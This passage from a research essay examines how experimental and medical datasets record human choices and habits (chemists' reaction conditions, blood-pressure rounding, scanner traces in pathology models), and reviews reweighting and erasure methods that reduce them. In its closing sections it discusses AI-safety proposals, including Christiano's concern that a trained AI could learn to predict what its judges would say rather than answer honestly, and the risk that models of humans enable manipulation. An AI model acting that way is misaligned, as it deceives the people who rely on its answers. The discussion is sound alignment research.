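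Some of the same researchers then looked for better conditions by experiment. In *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* (Angello, Rathore and colleagues, 2022), they used an algorithm and a robot to find conditions that suit many different starting materials, with the results of each round of experiments guiding the next. Chemistry World's *All Suzuki–Miyaura articles* credits the algorithm with "doubling yields". Better general conditions therefore existed, but learning what chemists usually did was a poor way to find them.

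*A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* explains that models of this kind predict the reaction conditions chemists use most often, regardless of yield. In *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022) trained models on electronic notebooks from the drug company AstraZeneca. The models' top three predictions included the chemists' choice about 90% of the time, but the models needed periodic retraining because chemists' preferences changed. Some of the new preferences may have reflected better catalysts.

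Automation doesn't necessarily remove human preferences either. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* (Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 66,000 small reactions that the drug company Roche ran in trays, many at a time. Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues note that people's involvement in designing the trays introduces biases.

### Recipes for solid materials

Chemists make many solid materials by grinding powders together and heating them for hours. *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024) looks back at what models learned from two collections of synthesis recipes that Sun helped to build. Software extracted the recipes from published papers, 31,782 for reactions between solids and 35,675 for reactions in solution.

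The models did fairly well by the usual measures. Given a target material and its ingredients, they explained 50 to 60% of the variation in heating temperature and about 30% of the variation in the logarithm of heating time. Another model suggested ingredients for complex oxides, and one of its first five suggestions matched the published ingredients 82% of the time. It found them in fewer attempts than a method that chose the most common oxides.

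Sun and David nevertheless argue that the models mostly captured how chemists think and offered little new guidance. The melting points of the ingredients contributed most to the temperature predictions. Chemists have a rule of thumb, Tammann's Rule, that solids should react above a third to a half of their melting points. Melting points may have been predictive because chemists had used this rule to set their ovens. Chemists also often choose heating times, such as overnight or 24 hours, for convenience.

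The temperature example is not conclusive. If Tammann's Rule is roughly true, melting points would predict good temperatures even if no chemist had heard of the rule. We can't tell from good predictions whether a model learned the rule from chemists' habits or from chemistry, because both lead to the same temperatures in this data.

Stronger evidence comes from a superconductor made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, because experiments have compared the alternatives. About 80% of the recipes use barium carbonate as the source of barium, and the average heating time for materials of this type is 54 hours. Sun and other researchers found that barium peroxide produced the superconductor in 25 minutes. Chemists have a reason to avoid the peroxide, which partly turns into carbonate in air, making it hard to weigh accurately. But a model trained on the recipes would be unlikely to suggest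 it, because so few chemists use it.

Sun learned more from the data by thinking about the people who wrote the recipes. He reasoned that a recipe with common ingredients and round numbers, such as 24 hours at 900 °C, probably worked easily. A chemist who reports unusual ingredients, a temperature of 835 °C or a time of 3.75 hours probably had to try many variations. Sun learned from chemists that a publishable recipe often takes 10 to 30 attempts, and that readers usually see only the last. The choice of temperature is therefore evidence about failed experiments missing from the dataset.

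This led him to some strange recipes in which chemists had first made an intermediate compound. One paper explained why. Chemists usually make an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum by mixing all three ingredients at once. The strontium and molybdenum react first, forming a very stable compound and using up 93% of the energy available to drive the reaction. Combining the strontium with the iron first leaves 75% of the energy for the final step. Sun and his colleagues found 20 more recipes that seem to use the same approach, and had a robotic laboratory test it on 35 materials. The new recipes often worked better than the standard ones. Some used ingredients that never appear in the collection, so a model trained on it would be very unlikely to propose them.

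Here, understanding chemists' reasons helped to discover something about nature. But a person did the reasoning, and had to return to the original papers because the extraction software had discarded the passages where chemists explained their reasons. The models that Sun and David reviewed had much less information than that person did.

### Forecasting discoveries

In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Sourati and Evans deliberately gave a model information about scientists. They wanted to predict the next materials that scientists would link to a useful property, such as turning heat into electricity, and the next drugs that scientists would link to a disease.

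Their baseline was an earlier method based on Word2Vec, a program that gives each word a position in a space where words used in similar contexts are close together. The method trains Word2Vec on the abstracts of scientific papers, then ranks materials by how close their names are to a word such as "thermoelectric".

Sourati and Evans replaced the abstracts with a network that links each paper's authors to the materials and properties it mentions. A program takes random walks through this network. Each walk starts at the property and moves to a random paper that mentions it. The program then picks a random material or author from that paper, moves to another paper with the same material or author, and continues for up to 20 steps. After 250,000 walks, it deletes the authors' names and trains Word2Vec on the remaining sequences as if they were sentences. The authors affect the result only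 by creating routes between materials and properties. For example, if someone who studies the immune system has also published on the hormone progesterone, the walks will often pass from one topic to the other.

Sourati and Evans used each method to pick 50 candidates, using only papers published before a cutoff date, and then checked how many later became discoveries. For energy materials, the new method was right about twice as often as the baseline. For drugs against 100 diseases, its precision was 43% higher than that of models that used only research content.

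The figure of "up to 400%" comes from the COVID-19 results. By the end of 2020, 36 to 38% of the drugs the new methods predicted had entered a COVID-related trial, compared with 10% for the baseline, and by July 2021 the figures were 42% and 12%. The new methods were 3.5 to 3.8 times as precise, an increase of 250 to 280%, so the 400% seems to be the ratio rounded up. The baseline was also close to chance, since about 7% of all the candidate drugs entered trials.

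A drug counted as a discovery if it entered a trial, "regardless of the studies' results". Predicting a useless drug was therefore correct if doctors chose to test it, and an effective drug that nobody tested counted as a wrong prediction. For energy materials, a discovery meant that an abstract mentioned the material and the property together for the first time. Both targets depend mainly on what people do, so predicting them is like predicting the choice term. Information about who knows what should therefore help, even if it doesn't indicate which drugs work.

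The timing of discoveries supports this. Sourati and Evans found that discoveries tended to come sooner when there was more overlap between the scientists who had published on the material and those who had published on the property. This held for all three energy properties and for COVID-19. The relationship was statistically significant for 67 of the 100 other diseases and ran in the expected direction for 66 of those, though it was usually weak. The network could also predict who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 scientists it ranked highest for heat-to-electricity materials, an average of 40% published such a discovery within a year.

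In another experiment, Sourati and Evans changed the method so that it could favor or avoid candidates socially close to the experts. They judged the candidates' merit with physical calculations for materials and data on protein interactions for diseases. As the method favored candidates socially farther from the experts, scientists became much less likely to discover them, but the merit scores fell more slowly and in some cases rose. For these candidates, then, a good forecast of human attention did not predict merit well. The merit scores are theoretical, so they don't prove that the neglected candidates would work.

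### How much the scientists add

Compared with Word2Vec, the new method adds authors but also replaces the words of the abstracts with a network of materials and properties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding authors. Sourati and Evans tried walks that ignored authors, and these still beat the Word2Vec baseline by a wide margin on energy materials. They suspect that vague words in the abstracts worsened the baseline's predictions.

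A fairer test of the authors' contribution compares the same network with and without the authors. Sourati and Evans did this with a different kind of neural network. Its predictions for the three energy properties came true 62%, 58% and 74% of the time with authors, and 48%, 50% and 58% of the time without them. Including authors clearly improved the predictions, but by much less than 400%.

Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, reran two of the original tasks ten times with different random walks. They found that the results depended heavily on the number of walks, and that adding more eventually made the forecasts worse. The table gives the share of the top 50 candidates that came true with the best number of walks, chosen in hindsight. It has two figures for forecasts that included authors because the researchers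 tried two ways of including them.

| Task | With authors | Without authors | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-to-electricity materials | 79.2% and 83.0% | 64.2% | 6.6% |
| COVID-19 drugs | 48.0% and 52.0% | 44.2% | 9.0% |

For COVID-19, including authors in the network added only 4 to 8 percentage points, while the original advantage over Word2Vec was about 30. With the 250,000 walks that Sourati and Evans had used, one way of including authors scored 44.4% and the other scored 33.2%, about the same as the 33.4% without authors. The comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues didn't rerun Word2Vec and used a slightly different set of candidate drugs. Still, most of the original improvement probably came from the network of drugs and topics, and a smaller part from the scientists. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that much of the useful information may lie in the relations between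 drugs, materials and concepts.

The network still reflects human choices after the authors are removed. Two topics are close together in the network because somebody decided to study them together. The network can also rank only materials already mentioned in recent papers, which excludes 2,892 of the 3,720 materials that scientists later linked to turning heat into electricity.

### Which kind of learning each study shows

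The models that Beker and colleagues tested had learned how often each option was chosen. Their extra accuracy on solvents means they had learned more than overall popularity, but the tests can't show whether they had also learned to recognize the source.

The recipe models in Sun and David's review also reflect which ingredients, temperatures and times chemists usually choose for each kind of material. Sun went much further by inferring what chemists had tried and why, but there is no evidence that the models did this.

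Blevins and Quigley show that a classifier they trained to identify the source of data can do so. Their second model might also have used authors' lasting traits, such as their favorite proteins, but the experiment can't show whether it did because the classifier had trained on every author in their data.

Sourati and Evans come closest to modeling what scientists know. Their network records what each scientist has studied and with whom, which is a lasting trait, and they used it successfully to predict both discoveries and discoverers. The study shows that this information helps predict human discoveries, but they supplied it themselves, so they didn't test whether a model would infer it from experimental data. They also didn't test whether the network captures scientists' beliefs and goals, for example by checking whether its forecasts change correctly when scientists learn that a promising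 drug has failed.

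## Instruments, units and recording habits

The result *r* in the result term is the recorded value. An instrument turned a physical quantity into a reading, and then a person or a program converted the reading to a unit, rounded it and entered it in a field on a form. These steps leave human traces in the result even when the experiment is fixed and its choice was ignorable. For example, nurses would still round blood pressure readings if a lottery decided which patients to measure.

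### The last digit of a blood pressure

Doctors record blood pressure as two numbers in millimeters of mercury (mm Hg): the systolic pressure when the heart beats and the diastolic pressure between beats. Across many patients, the last digit of an accurate reading should be close to random. Tolonen, Koponen and colleagues (2015), in *Challenges in standardization of blood pressure measurement at the population level*, compared the digits in 12 pilot health surveys around Europe. Staff in one of them, survey B, used a mercury gauge, which people read by eye while listening to the pulse through a stethoscope. Their systolic readings ended in these digits:

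| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of readings | 33% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 5% | 22% | 5% | 4% | 9% | 4% |

A predictor that treats all ten digits as equally likely has a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, on the last digit. One that has learned these shares has a loss of 1.60 bits when the digit is 0 and 5.06 bits when it is 3, for an average of 2.83 bits. Learning the habit lowers the loss by 0.49 bits per reading. Staff measured only 111 people, three times each, and in a sample that small, chance makes the reduction look about 0.02 bits larger than it is.

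In the other two surveys with mercury gauges, every reading ended in an even digit, as expected from a scale with a line every 2 mm Hg. The five even digits were about equally common. Learning this rule saves about 1 bit per reading, twice as much as learning the preference for 0 and 5 in survey B. If half of a dataset came from survey B and half from one of the even-digit surveys, a single last digit would supply about 0.32 of the 1 bit needed to identify which survey a reading came from. In the nine surveys with automatic devices, the last digits were mostly spread almost evenly.

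*Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* (Kottke, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) followed 11 American clinics that replaced manual gauges with automatic monitors in 2012. Nurses using the manual gauges were told to record the nearest even digit, so 20% of readings should have ended in 0, but 32.8% did. A model that learns this share saves at least 0.065 bits per reading, or about 55,000 bits over the 849,978 manual readings. With the automatic monitors, 12.4% of readings ended in 0 instead of the expected 10%, and learning that share saves only about 0.004 bits per reading.

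The new monitors also gave systolic readings that averaged 5.1 mm Hg higher, after adjustment for differences between the patients. The share of visits whose last reading was below 140/90, a common cutoff for high blood pressure, fell from 86.9% to 81.5%. Yet in an equal mix of manual and automatic readings, knowing which method produced each reading would save only about 0.015 bits through this shift in the average. Knowing it would save about four times as much through the preference for zero, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a trace matters.

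One person usually fills in several fields, so a recording habit can link them. *Examining the effectiveness of telemonitoring with routinely acquired blood pressure data* reports that systolic and diastolic pressure both ended in zero in 11% of readings taken at doctors' surgeries, compared with 1.7% of telemonitored readings. Some double zeros would occur by chance even if staff rounded each number separately. In *Pilot Study of Intelligent Office Blood Pressure Measurement Model in Shanghai, China*, 23.3% of conventional systolic readings and 27.7% of diastolic ones ended in zero, and at those rates about 6% of readings would have two zeros by chance. That is below the 11% in the first study, so someone who rounds one number probably tends to round the other, in which case a model that sees the first can better predict the second.

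Even with thermometers, staff sometimes record a preferred value instead of the actual reading. In *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*, 15.0% of 4.4 million hospital temperatures were exactly 36.0 °C. The study estimates that for 11.3% of all the readings, staff had entered 36.0 in place of another value.

### Three kinds of trace

von Dadelszen, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements*, examined 911,500 pressures from 51,875 women, most of them pregnant, in six African and Asian countries. Health workers read each number off a digital display and typed it into another device. The data contains traces of equipment, of convention and of the workers' interests.

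Diastolic readings of exactly 62 mm Hg were overrepresented, at 6.6% of the total. Von Dadelszen and colleagues attribute this excess to an error in how the two models of monitor calculate diastolic pressure. The data also show a convention of rounding, with 14.2% of values ending in 0 and 10.8% in 5, although the workers only had to copy the display. A predictor that learns these final-digit frequencies saves about 0.014 bits per value.

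The relevant trace appears around a systolic pressure of 140, the reading at which health workers in some of the trials that supplied the data had to start referring the woman for further care. Pakistan and Mozambique had fewer readings of 140 or more than expected from the number just below. In India there was some evidence of an excess from 140 upward, and stronger evidence of one at the diastolic cutoff of 90. Von Dadelszen and colleagues wonder whether workers had learned different things about the importance of finding high blood pressure, or worried about the extra work. Extra work can't be the whole explanation, because readings of 140 were also scarce in Mozambique in an observational study that set no such threshold.

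Averaging two readings from each visit removed most of the digit preference and reduced the share of 62s to 4.8%. It didn't remove the avoidance of 140 in Pakistan.

### Medical centers in tissue slides

Equipment leaves much stronger traces in images. To diagnose cancer, laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, stain them with dyes and scan them. The colors and fine detail of the image depend on the dyes, the procedure and the scanner. Developers train large image models on these slides without labels, then feed a model's internal representation of each small patch of tissue to simpler classifiers.

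*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten such models on 2,000 patches from five medical centers and five types of cancer. Every type came from at least three centers, so the cancer type alone couldn't identify the center. One simple classifier was trained to predict the cancer type from each model's representation, and another to predict the center. With Phikon-v2's representations, the classifiers got the cancer type right 83% of the time and the center 99.3%. With UNI's, the figures were 71% and 96%.

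The two tasks may not be equally hard, since some patches contain too little tissue structure to show where in the body they came from. De Jong and colleagues therefore also took the 50 patches that each model represents as most similar to a given patch, and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its center. Only Virchow2 had more matches for cancer type than for center, by a ratio of 1.2. The center also affected mistakes. When a classifier using Phikon-v2 named the wrong cancer, the closest patches responsible for the error came from the same center as the test patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

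Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models on 20,400 patches of lymph node. Weighting each category equally, classifiers told tumor from normal tissue with 93 to 99% accuracy and identified the center each patch came from with 91 to 100% accuracy. For each patch, Grisi and colleagues then compared its distance from patches with the same diagnosis but a different center to its distance from patches with the same center but a different diagnosis. In 13 of the 20 models, the typical patch was closer to those with the same diagnosis. The share of patches that were at least as close to those from the same center ranged from 12.9% in Virchow2 to 99.3% in Hibou-L.

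Grisi and colleagues explain that training without labels rewards a model for capturing whatever patterns recur in the images, including those caused by stains and scanners. Many of these models learn by matching different views of the same image rather than by minimizing log loss on a recorded result, so we can't convert the reward into bits as we can for blood pressure. A model can retain traces of stains and scanners without training on slides. A classifier using DINOv2-B, which learned from ordinary images, identified a slide's medical center with 91% accuracy. But several of the slide models allowed nearly perfect identification, so training on slides may strengthen these traces.

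### How much of the signature is equipment

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) gave ten slide models extra training to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. Their average score on a later version of the robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. This version runs from 0, where similarity follows the center, to 1, where it follows the biology. The models' average score on 63 slide-level tasks also rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6, so the lost information about centers doesn't seem to have been useful for diagnosis.

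Phikon-v2 changed the most visibly. Before the extra training, its representations of lymph node patches from five Dutch centers formed clusters that partly matched the centers and had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterward, the clusters mostly matched the presence of cancer and hardly matched the centers, though none of the five centers had supplied data for the extra training.

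*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that the earlier paper doesn't describe its training method, and presents a similar one in full. Its training data contained the same tissue under 50 combinations of ten stains and five scanners. The model was given a patch in one combination and had to find the same spot in another combination among 900 candidates. All the candidates had the same stain and scanner, so the model couldn't use either to identify the match.

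| Model | Index before | After the method of Filiot and colleagues | After training on matched stains and scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The matched images differed mainly in stain and scanner, so this improvement suggests that much of what looks like a hospital's signature comes from those two sources. The researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated the result somewhat. A high index means only that biology usually outweighs the center when the two conflict, so a classifier might still be able to recover the center.

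Other corrections have worked less well. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study of 20 models in which Kömen and other researchers standardized the images' colors and adjusted the models' representations. Even together, these steps didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy from one center to another.

A model can learn traces of the equipment without learning to identify the source of the data. Three of the five Dutch centers used the same model of scanner, and before the extra training, Phikon-v2 grouped their patches into a single cluster. The other two centers each had a different scanner and formed their own clusters. To a large extent, the model had separated the patches by scanner rather than by hospital. This is little evidence that it had modeled anyone's thinking, even though people chose the scanners.

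A model can still use an equipment trace as a shortcut to the diagnosis. If one hospital sends mostly malignant samples and another mostly benign ones, recognizing the scanner helps it predict cancer. This would reduce the result term even if the model learns nothing about what doctors think.

### Units and category boundaries

Conventions are facts about people, but a model can usually learn them as frequencies in the data. To predict a clinic's body temperature readings, it has to infer whether the clinic uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. The unit may help identify the clinic's country, but a convention that everyone in the data follows doesn't help distinguish one source from another.

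Category boundaries work in the same way. Blood pressure varies continuously, but a pregnant woman counts as having hypertension once her systolic pressure reaches 140 or her diastolic pressure reaches 90. Doctors could have chosen other thresholds, and von Dadelszen and colleagues found that lowering both by 5 for measurements in the community would identify more of the women at risk of complications. A model that predicts the diagnosis must therefore learn the thresholds doctors use, which can't be derived exactly from physiology. But it needs only those two numbers and doesn't have to represent why doctors chose them.

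### What people thought worth recording

A form also reflects its designers' interests. For example, somebody decided that a reaction record should have a column for yield, and perhaps none for the color of the mixture. But if every record in a dataset has a value for yield, a model can predict that the value will be there without knowing why anyone wanted the column, so training on that dataset doesn't reward it for learning the reason.

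A model is rewarded for modeling the people who record data when they fill in some fields and leave others blank. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients with severe disease had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results, and 6.85 times as many with medication orders, as patients in the healthiest category. The number of entries is therefore evidence about a patient's health, much like the timing of the blood tests that Agniel and colleagues studied.

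Filling in missing values doesn't necessarily remove this evidence. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used 39 laboratory measurements, which doctors rarely order all at once. The researchers trained one model to estimate the missing values, then used a second to predict complications. They acknowledge that the second model could still partly infer which measurements doctors had taken.

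Traces of interest are the most likely of the three to lead a model beyond identifying the source, because they depend on what someone suspected or wanted. But a simple table can capture many of them. For example, a model needs only each country's usual distribution of values to predict the shortage of readings above 140.

Lowering the referral threshold to 135 would be a good test of whether a model had learned more than the old distribution. If it hadn't, it would still predict a shortage beginning at 140. A model that represented the workers' reluctance to refer women, and knew about the new rule, should predict a shortage beginning at 135.

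### Whether any category is free of people

Some critics of Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal doubt that an AI could avoid human models, because practically every category we use is implicitly human. For example, researchers have proposed AI systems that limit their side effects. Such a system must distinguish important changes from trivial ones, such as the passage of time, and that distinction depends on what people value. One critic suggested that quantum field theory might be the only exception, but wasn't sure. By this standard, even a chemical yield is a human category, since it counts only the product the chemist wanted.

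The aim is to avoid particular hazards, such as manipulation, not to remove every human influence. A definition of "human-independent" that permits only the concepts of fundamental physics is wrong for this purpose. Developers should instead ask which kinds of knowledge would contribute to those hazards.

The critics answer that physics is still a useful standard of comparison because it helps show where human influence enters. They also warn that developers who try to minimize human modeling might end up with a system that models humans less, but does so implicitly and in ways that are hard to understand.

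For most recording traces, the reply seems right. A system can't deceive anyone just by knowing that a monitor displays 62 too often or that a gauge has only even numbers. The avoidance of 140 is more worrying, because it may reveal which results a health worker would rather not report, and so which errors they might be glad to accept. The critics' warning seems partly right here, because developers who looked only for the largest reductions in bits would find the even digits before the avoidance of 140.

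## Filtering, reweighting and erasing traces of the choosers

Developers who want a scientific model to learn less about people can clean the records, change how much each record counts in training, or edit the model. Some of these methods change the choice term or the result term, while others leave the reward for modeling the choosers unchanged.

### Deleting names and metadata

The easiest method is to delete the fields that identify people, such as the experimenters' initials in the reaction numbers that Jia and colleagues published. A generative model then no longer has to predict the initials, which lowers the choice term a little, and no model can use them to predict anything else.

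In simple cases like the drying-salt example, where a record contains no other clue to its laboratory, this removes the reward for recognizing the source. Developers would also have to shuffle the records so that the model doesn't see several in a row from one laboratory.

Most real records contain more clues. Blevins and Quigley found that a molecule's structure provided about half of the information needed to identify an author, and deleting the names doesn't remove that information. Developers can't delete the structure, because a model needs it to predict what the molecule does.

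Removing names can still change what a model learns. Cohen and Lechtenbörger (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained language models on text in which they had anonymized named entities, such as people and places. The models relied less on remembered facts and more on the evidence they were given, and did up to 20 to 25% better than standard models in some tests with imperfect evidence. But while it is hard for a model to store facts about a person without a name, a chemist's habits still show up in unsigned records.

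### Testing on new sources

Blevins and Quigley recommend that benchmark builders test models on unfamiliar authors, laboratories or sites, keep and report the source information, and check how well a model does when it receives only the source. Developers who permanently delete the names can do none of this, so it is better to store the names separately.

A model that does well on familiar laboratories and badly on new ones has probably been using source identification as a shortcut. Testing for this doesn't change the training data or either term of the loss, so every step of training still rewards the shortcut. Developers who train many models and keep the one that does best on new laboratories select against the shortcut, but only among finished models.

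The test also fails to detect knowledge about chemists in general. A model that has learned what chemists usually want from a reaction will do well on a laboratory it has never encountered, and so will a model that has learned chemistry. A good score on new sources is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned to model humans.

### Giving rare choices more weight

Inverse-probability weighting makes each record count in training in proportion to one divided by the probability that someone would choose that experiment, so unpopular experiments count for more.

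Suppose chemists want to know which of 200 candidate molecules dissolve in water. Half of the molecules are small and half are large, and the chemists prefer to test small ones.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 100 |
| Tested | 80 | 20 |
| Tested and dissolved | 48 | 4 |
| Probability of a test | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight per record | 1.25 | 5 |
| Weighted number tested | 100 | 100 |
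| Weighted number dissolved | 60 | 20 |

In the raw data, 52 of 100 molecules dissolve. In the weighted data, 80 of 200 do, or 40%. That is the correct rate for all the candidates if the untested molecules of each size dissolve as often as the tested ones.

Weighting also changes the choice term. In the raw data, a generative model saves 0.28 bits per record by learning that chemists prefer small molecules. In the weighted data, the two sizes are equally common, so learning this preference no longer saves any bits.

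After weighting, knowing which chemist or laboratory made the choice can still help a model predict it, sometimes more than before. In the drying-salt example, weights of 1/0.8 for magnesium sulfate and 1/0.2 for sodium sulfate make the salts equally common. But only one laboratory ever uses sodium sulfate, and its sodium sulfate records now count for much more, so the saving from knowing the laboratory rises from 0.24 bits per record to 0.42 bits per weighted record. If developers know which laboratory each record came from, they could instead base the weights on how often that laboratory uses each salt. But this can't balance the salts for the laboratory that always uses magnesium sulfate, because it has no sodium sulfate records to give more weight to.

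The result term is harder to fix. Weights that depend only on the recorded description don't change the best prediction of the result from that description. A model with limited capacity will devote more of it to unpopular experiments, but the choice of experiment can still carry information about the result. The expert and the novice from the earlier example each pick option A half the time, so all their records get the same weight, and telling the two people apart still saves 0.045 bits.

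Weighting can remove that saving if the dataset records the hidden fact *Z* that guided the expert. The expert picks the better option 90% of the time, so those records get a weight of 1/0.9 and the others get 1/0.1. The two kinds of record then have equal total weight. Since they succeed 80% and 20% of the time, the weighted success rate is 50%, the same as if someone had imposed the options. A model trained on these weighted records, but not shown *Z*, would not predict them any better by distinguishing the expert from the novice.

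So the method needs a record of everything that affected both the choice and the result. Without one, it can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the chemists had run unrecorded trials on the large molecules before choosing which to test, and 16 of the 20 they tested dissolved, although only 20 of all 100 large candidates would. The raw data now gives a rate of 64% and the weighted data gives 70%, while the true rate is still 40%. The weights assume that the 20 tested molecules are typical of the other 80, but the chemists picked them because they seemed more likely to dissolve.

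Reweighting also magnifies measurement errors for molecules that scientists rarely choose. A molecule with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being tested gets a weight of 1,000, so one bad measurement can distort the whole model.

### A trial on chemical properties

Liu and Kashima (2022), in *Chemical property prediction under experimental biases*, tried weighting on 15 molecular properties. Nobody knows exactly why chemists chose the molecules in real datasets, so Liu and Kashima simulated the choices. They took 12 of the properties from QM9, a collection of 134,000 small molecules, and one from each of three other collections. They set aside a random tenth of the molecules for testing, then drew training molecules from the rest in four biased ways. These favored molecules with few atoms, few single bonds, a large energy gap (often a sign of stability), or a high value of the property to be predicted.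 They repeated the whole procedure 30 times.

The weights came from a network trained to tell the biased training molecules from the random test molecules by their structure. It was right 76 to 87% of the time, depending on the bias. A second network then learned to predict the property, with each training molecule's error multiplied by its weight.

Weighting significantly reduced the error for five QM9 properties under all four biases, and for three other properties under three of the biases. Results were mixed for the remaining four QM9 properties and the three other collections, and weighting sometimes made the predictions significantly worse. On QM9, weighting helped most with the biases toward few atoms and few single bonds, where the first network was also most accurate.

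The bias toward high values violates the method's main assumption, because the choice of molecules depends on the result. Weighting still improved some predictions, presumably because a molecule's structure partly predicts its properties. But for dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread, Liu and Kashima didn't find the usual improvement among molecules with low values, which the biased sampling had mostly left out.

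They also tried counterfactual regression, which uses weights but also trains the network so that its internal representations of the biased molecules, as a group, resemble those of the random ones. This improved the predictions in nearly all the cases where simple weighting had failed, but made no significant difference for four measures of energy on which simple weighting had worked well.

Liu and Kashima explain some of the failures by noting that the features that distinguish popular molecules from unpopular ones may also help predict the property. Internal energy, for example, depends heavily on how many atoms a molecule has. If chemists favor small molecules, removing information about their preferences from a representation also removes information about size, and with it much of the information needed to predict energy.

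Both methods relied on a random sample of the candidate molecules, though they didn't need its measured properties. Later work has tried to avoid needing such a sample. *Combatting over-specialization bias in growing chemical databases* describes two methods, imitate and mimic, as the only ones its authors know of that look for bias without a random sample or other information about the bias. *Link Prediction in Chemical Compound Network Under Observation Bias*, by Inui, Harada and colleagues, studies the same problem for interactions between compounds.

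Liu and Kashima aimed for accuracy on neglected molecules. That is useful, but their simulations don't show whether weighting makes a model learn less about chemists, because a formula made the choices.

### Erasing the source from the model

Developers can also use adversarial training to try to keep the source out of a model's internal state. A second model is trained to predict the source from the main model's internal state, and the main model is penalized when the second model succeeds. This penalty is added to the prediction loss, which keeps both of its terms. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits for each bit the second model recovers. Fully representing whether a record came from the expert or the novice would then add a penalty of 0.1 bits but reduce the prediction loss by only 0.045 bits, so training would favor hiding the source.

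This protects only against readers no better than the second model. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a version of this game, called RLACE, in which the second model is linear, so it only multiplies the internal numbers by fixed amounts and adds the results. A more complicated reader might still find the source.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a method for linear readers that doesn't need a game. It proves that no linear classifier can identify the source better than a constant guess if and only if the average internal state is the same for every source. The method first rescales the internal numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. It then removes the directions in which the sources' averages differ and undoes the rescaling. No other linear edit that makes the averages equal has a smaller average squared change in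 the internal state.

Two laboratories can have equal averages and still differ greatly. If some internal number is always 0 for one laboratory and is −1 or 1 equally often for another, both averages are 0, but squaring the number distinguishes the laboratories. The guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the edit. Developers apply LEACE to an existing internal state, so it doesn't change either term of the loss that the model trained on.

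Erasure causes problems when the chooser and the result are correlated. Suppose one of a model's internal numbers is 1 when a reaction will succeed and 0 when it will fail. It averages 0.74 over the expert's reactions and 0.50 over the novice's, so it partly reveals the chooser even though it represents only the result. An eraser could equalize the averages by removing the number, but that would ruin the prediction. It could instead subtract 0.24 from the number for all the expert's reactions, but a success would then be 0.76 for the expert and 1 for the novice, so anyone who knew that a reaction had succeeded could tell from the number who chose it.

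*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that this dilemma is general for linear readers. If the source and the result are correlated, an eraser can't hide the source both overall and among records with the same result unless it also removes everything a linear reader could use to predict the result.

They tested this on chest X-rays. In their example, a hospital wants to share a model's internal representations so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have a chest tube. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with these tubes, so the tube is a trace of a medical decision and is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After He and colleagues used LEACE to erase the tube from the representations, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a classifier looking for tubes did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis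 alone.

They then changed the method to erase information about the tube separately within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost, and within each diagnosis it leaked about as much as LEACE did. The drawback is that the diagnosis itself still partly predicts whether there is a tube.

When the source has little to do with the result, erasing traces of it may not hurt a model's performance. As described earlier, extra training made models of tissue slides less sensitive to differences in stains and scanners, and their average score on other tasks rose slightly. Informative choice is the harder case because the chooser is correlated with the result.

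### Hiding people from a stronger learner

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a more ambitious version of this idea in 2021, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. Suppose people train an AI to answer questions by rewarding the answers they judge to be correct. The AI might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a person would say, which would earn just as much reward. If it knew very little about people, predicting them would be harder, so answering honestly might be easier to learn.

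Christiano didn't expect this to work well, partly because human artifacts leak information about people, as described earlier. That information would help an AI predict people's answers but might not help it answer honestly. The training itself also leaks information, because an AI could learn from the rewarded answers how to translate its own picture of the world into a human one. Hiding other facts about people wouldn't prevent this.

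Christiano also compared hiding facts from increasingly capable systems to "security through obscurity", which in computing means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans. But he acknowledged that hiding information would defeat some of his specific arguments that the problem was hard, and said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

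The objection about rewarded answers doesn't apply to a model that only predicts chemical data, since nobody judges its outputs. The other two objections do apply, because people designed the experiments and better models will learn more from them.

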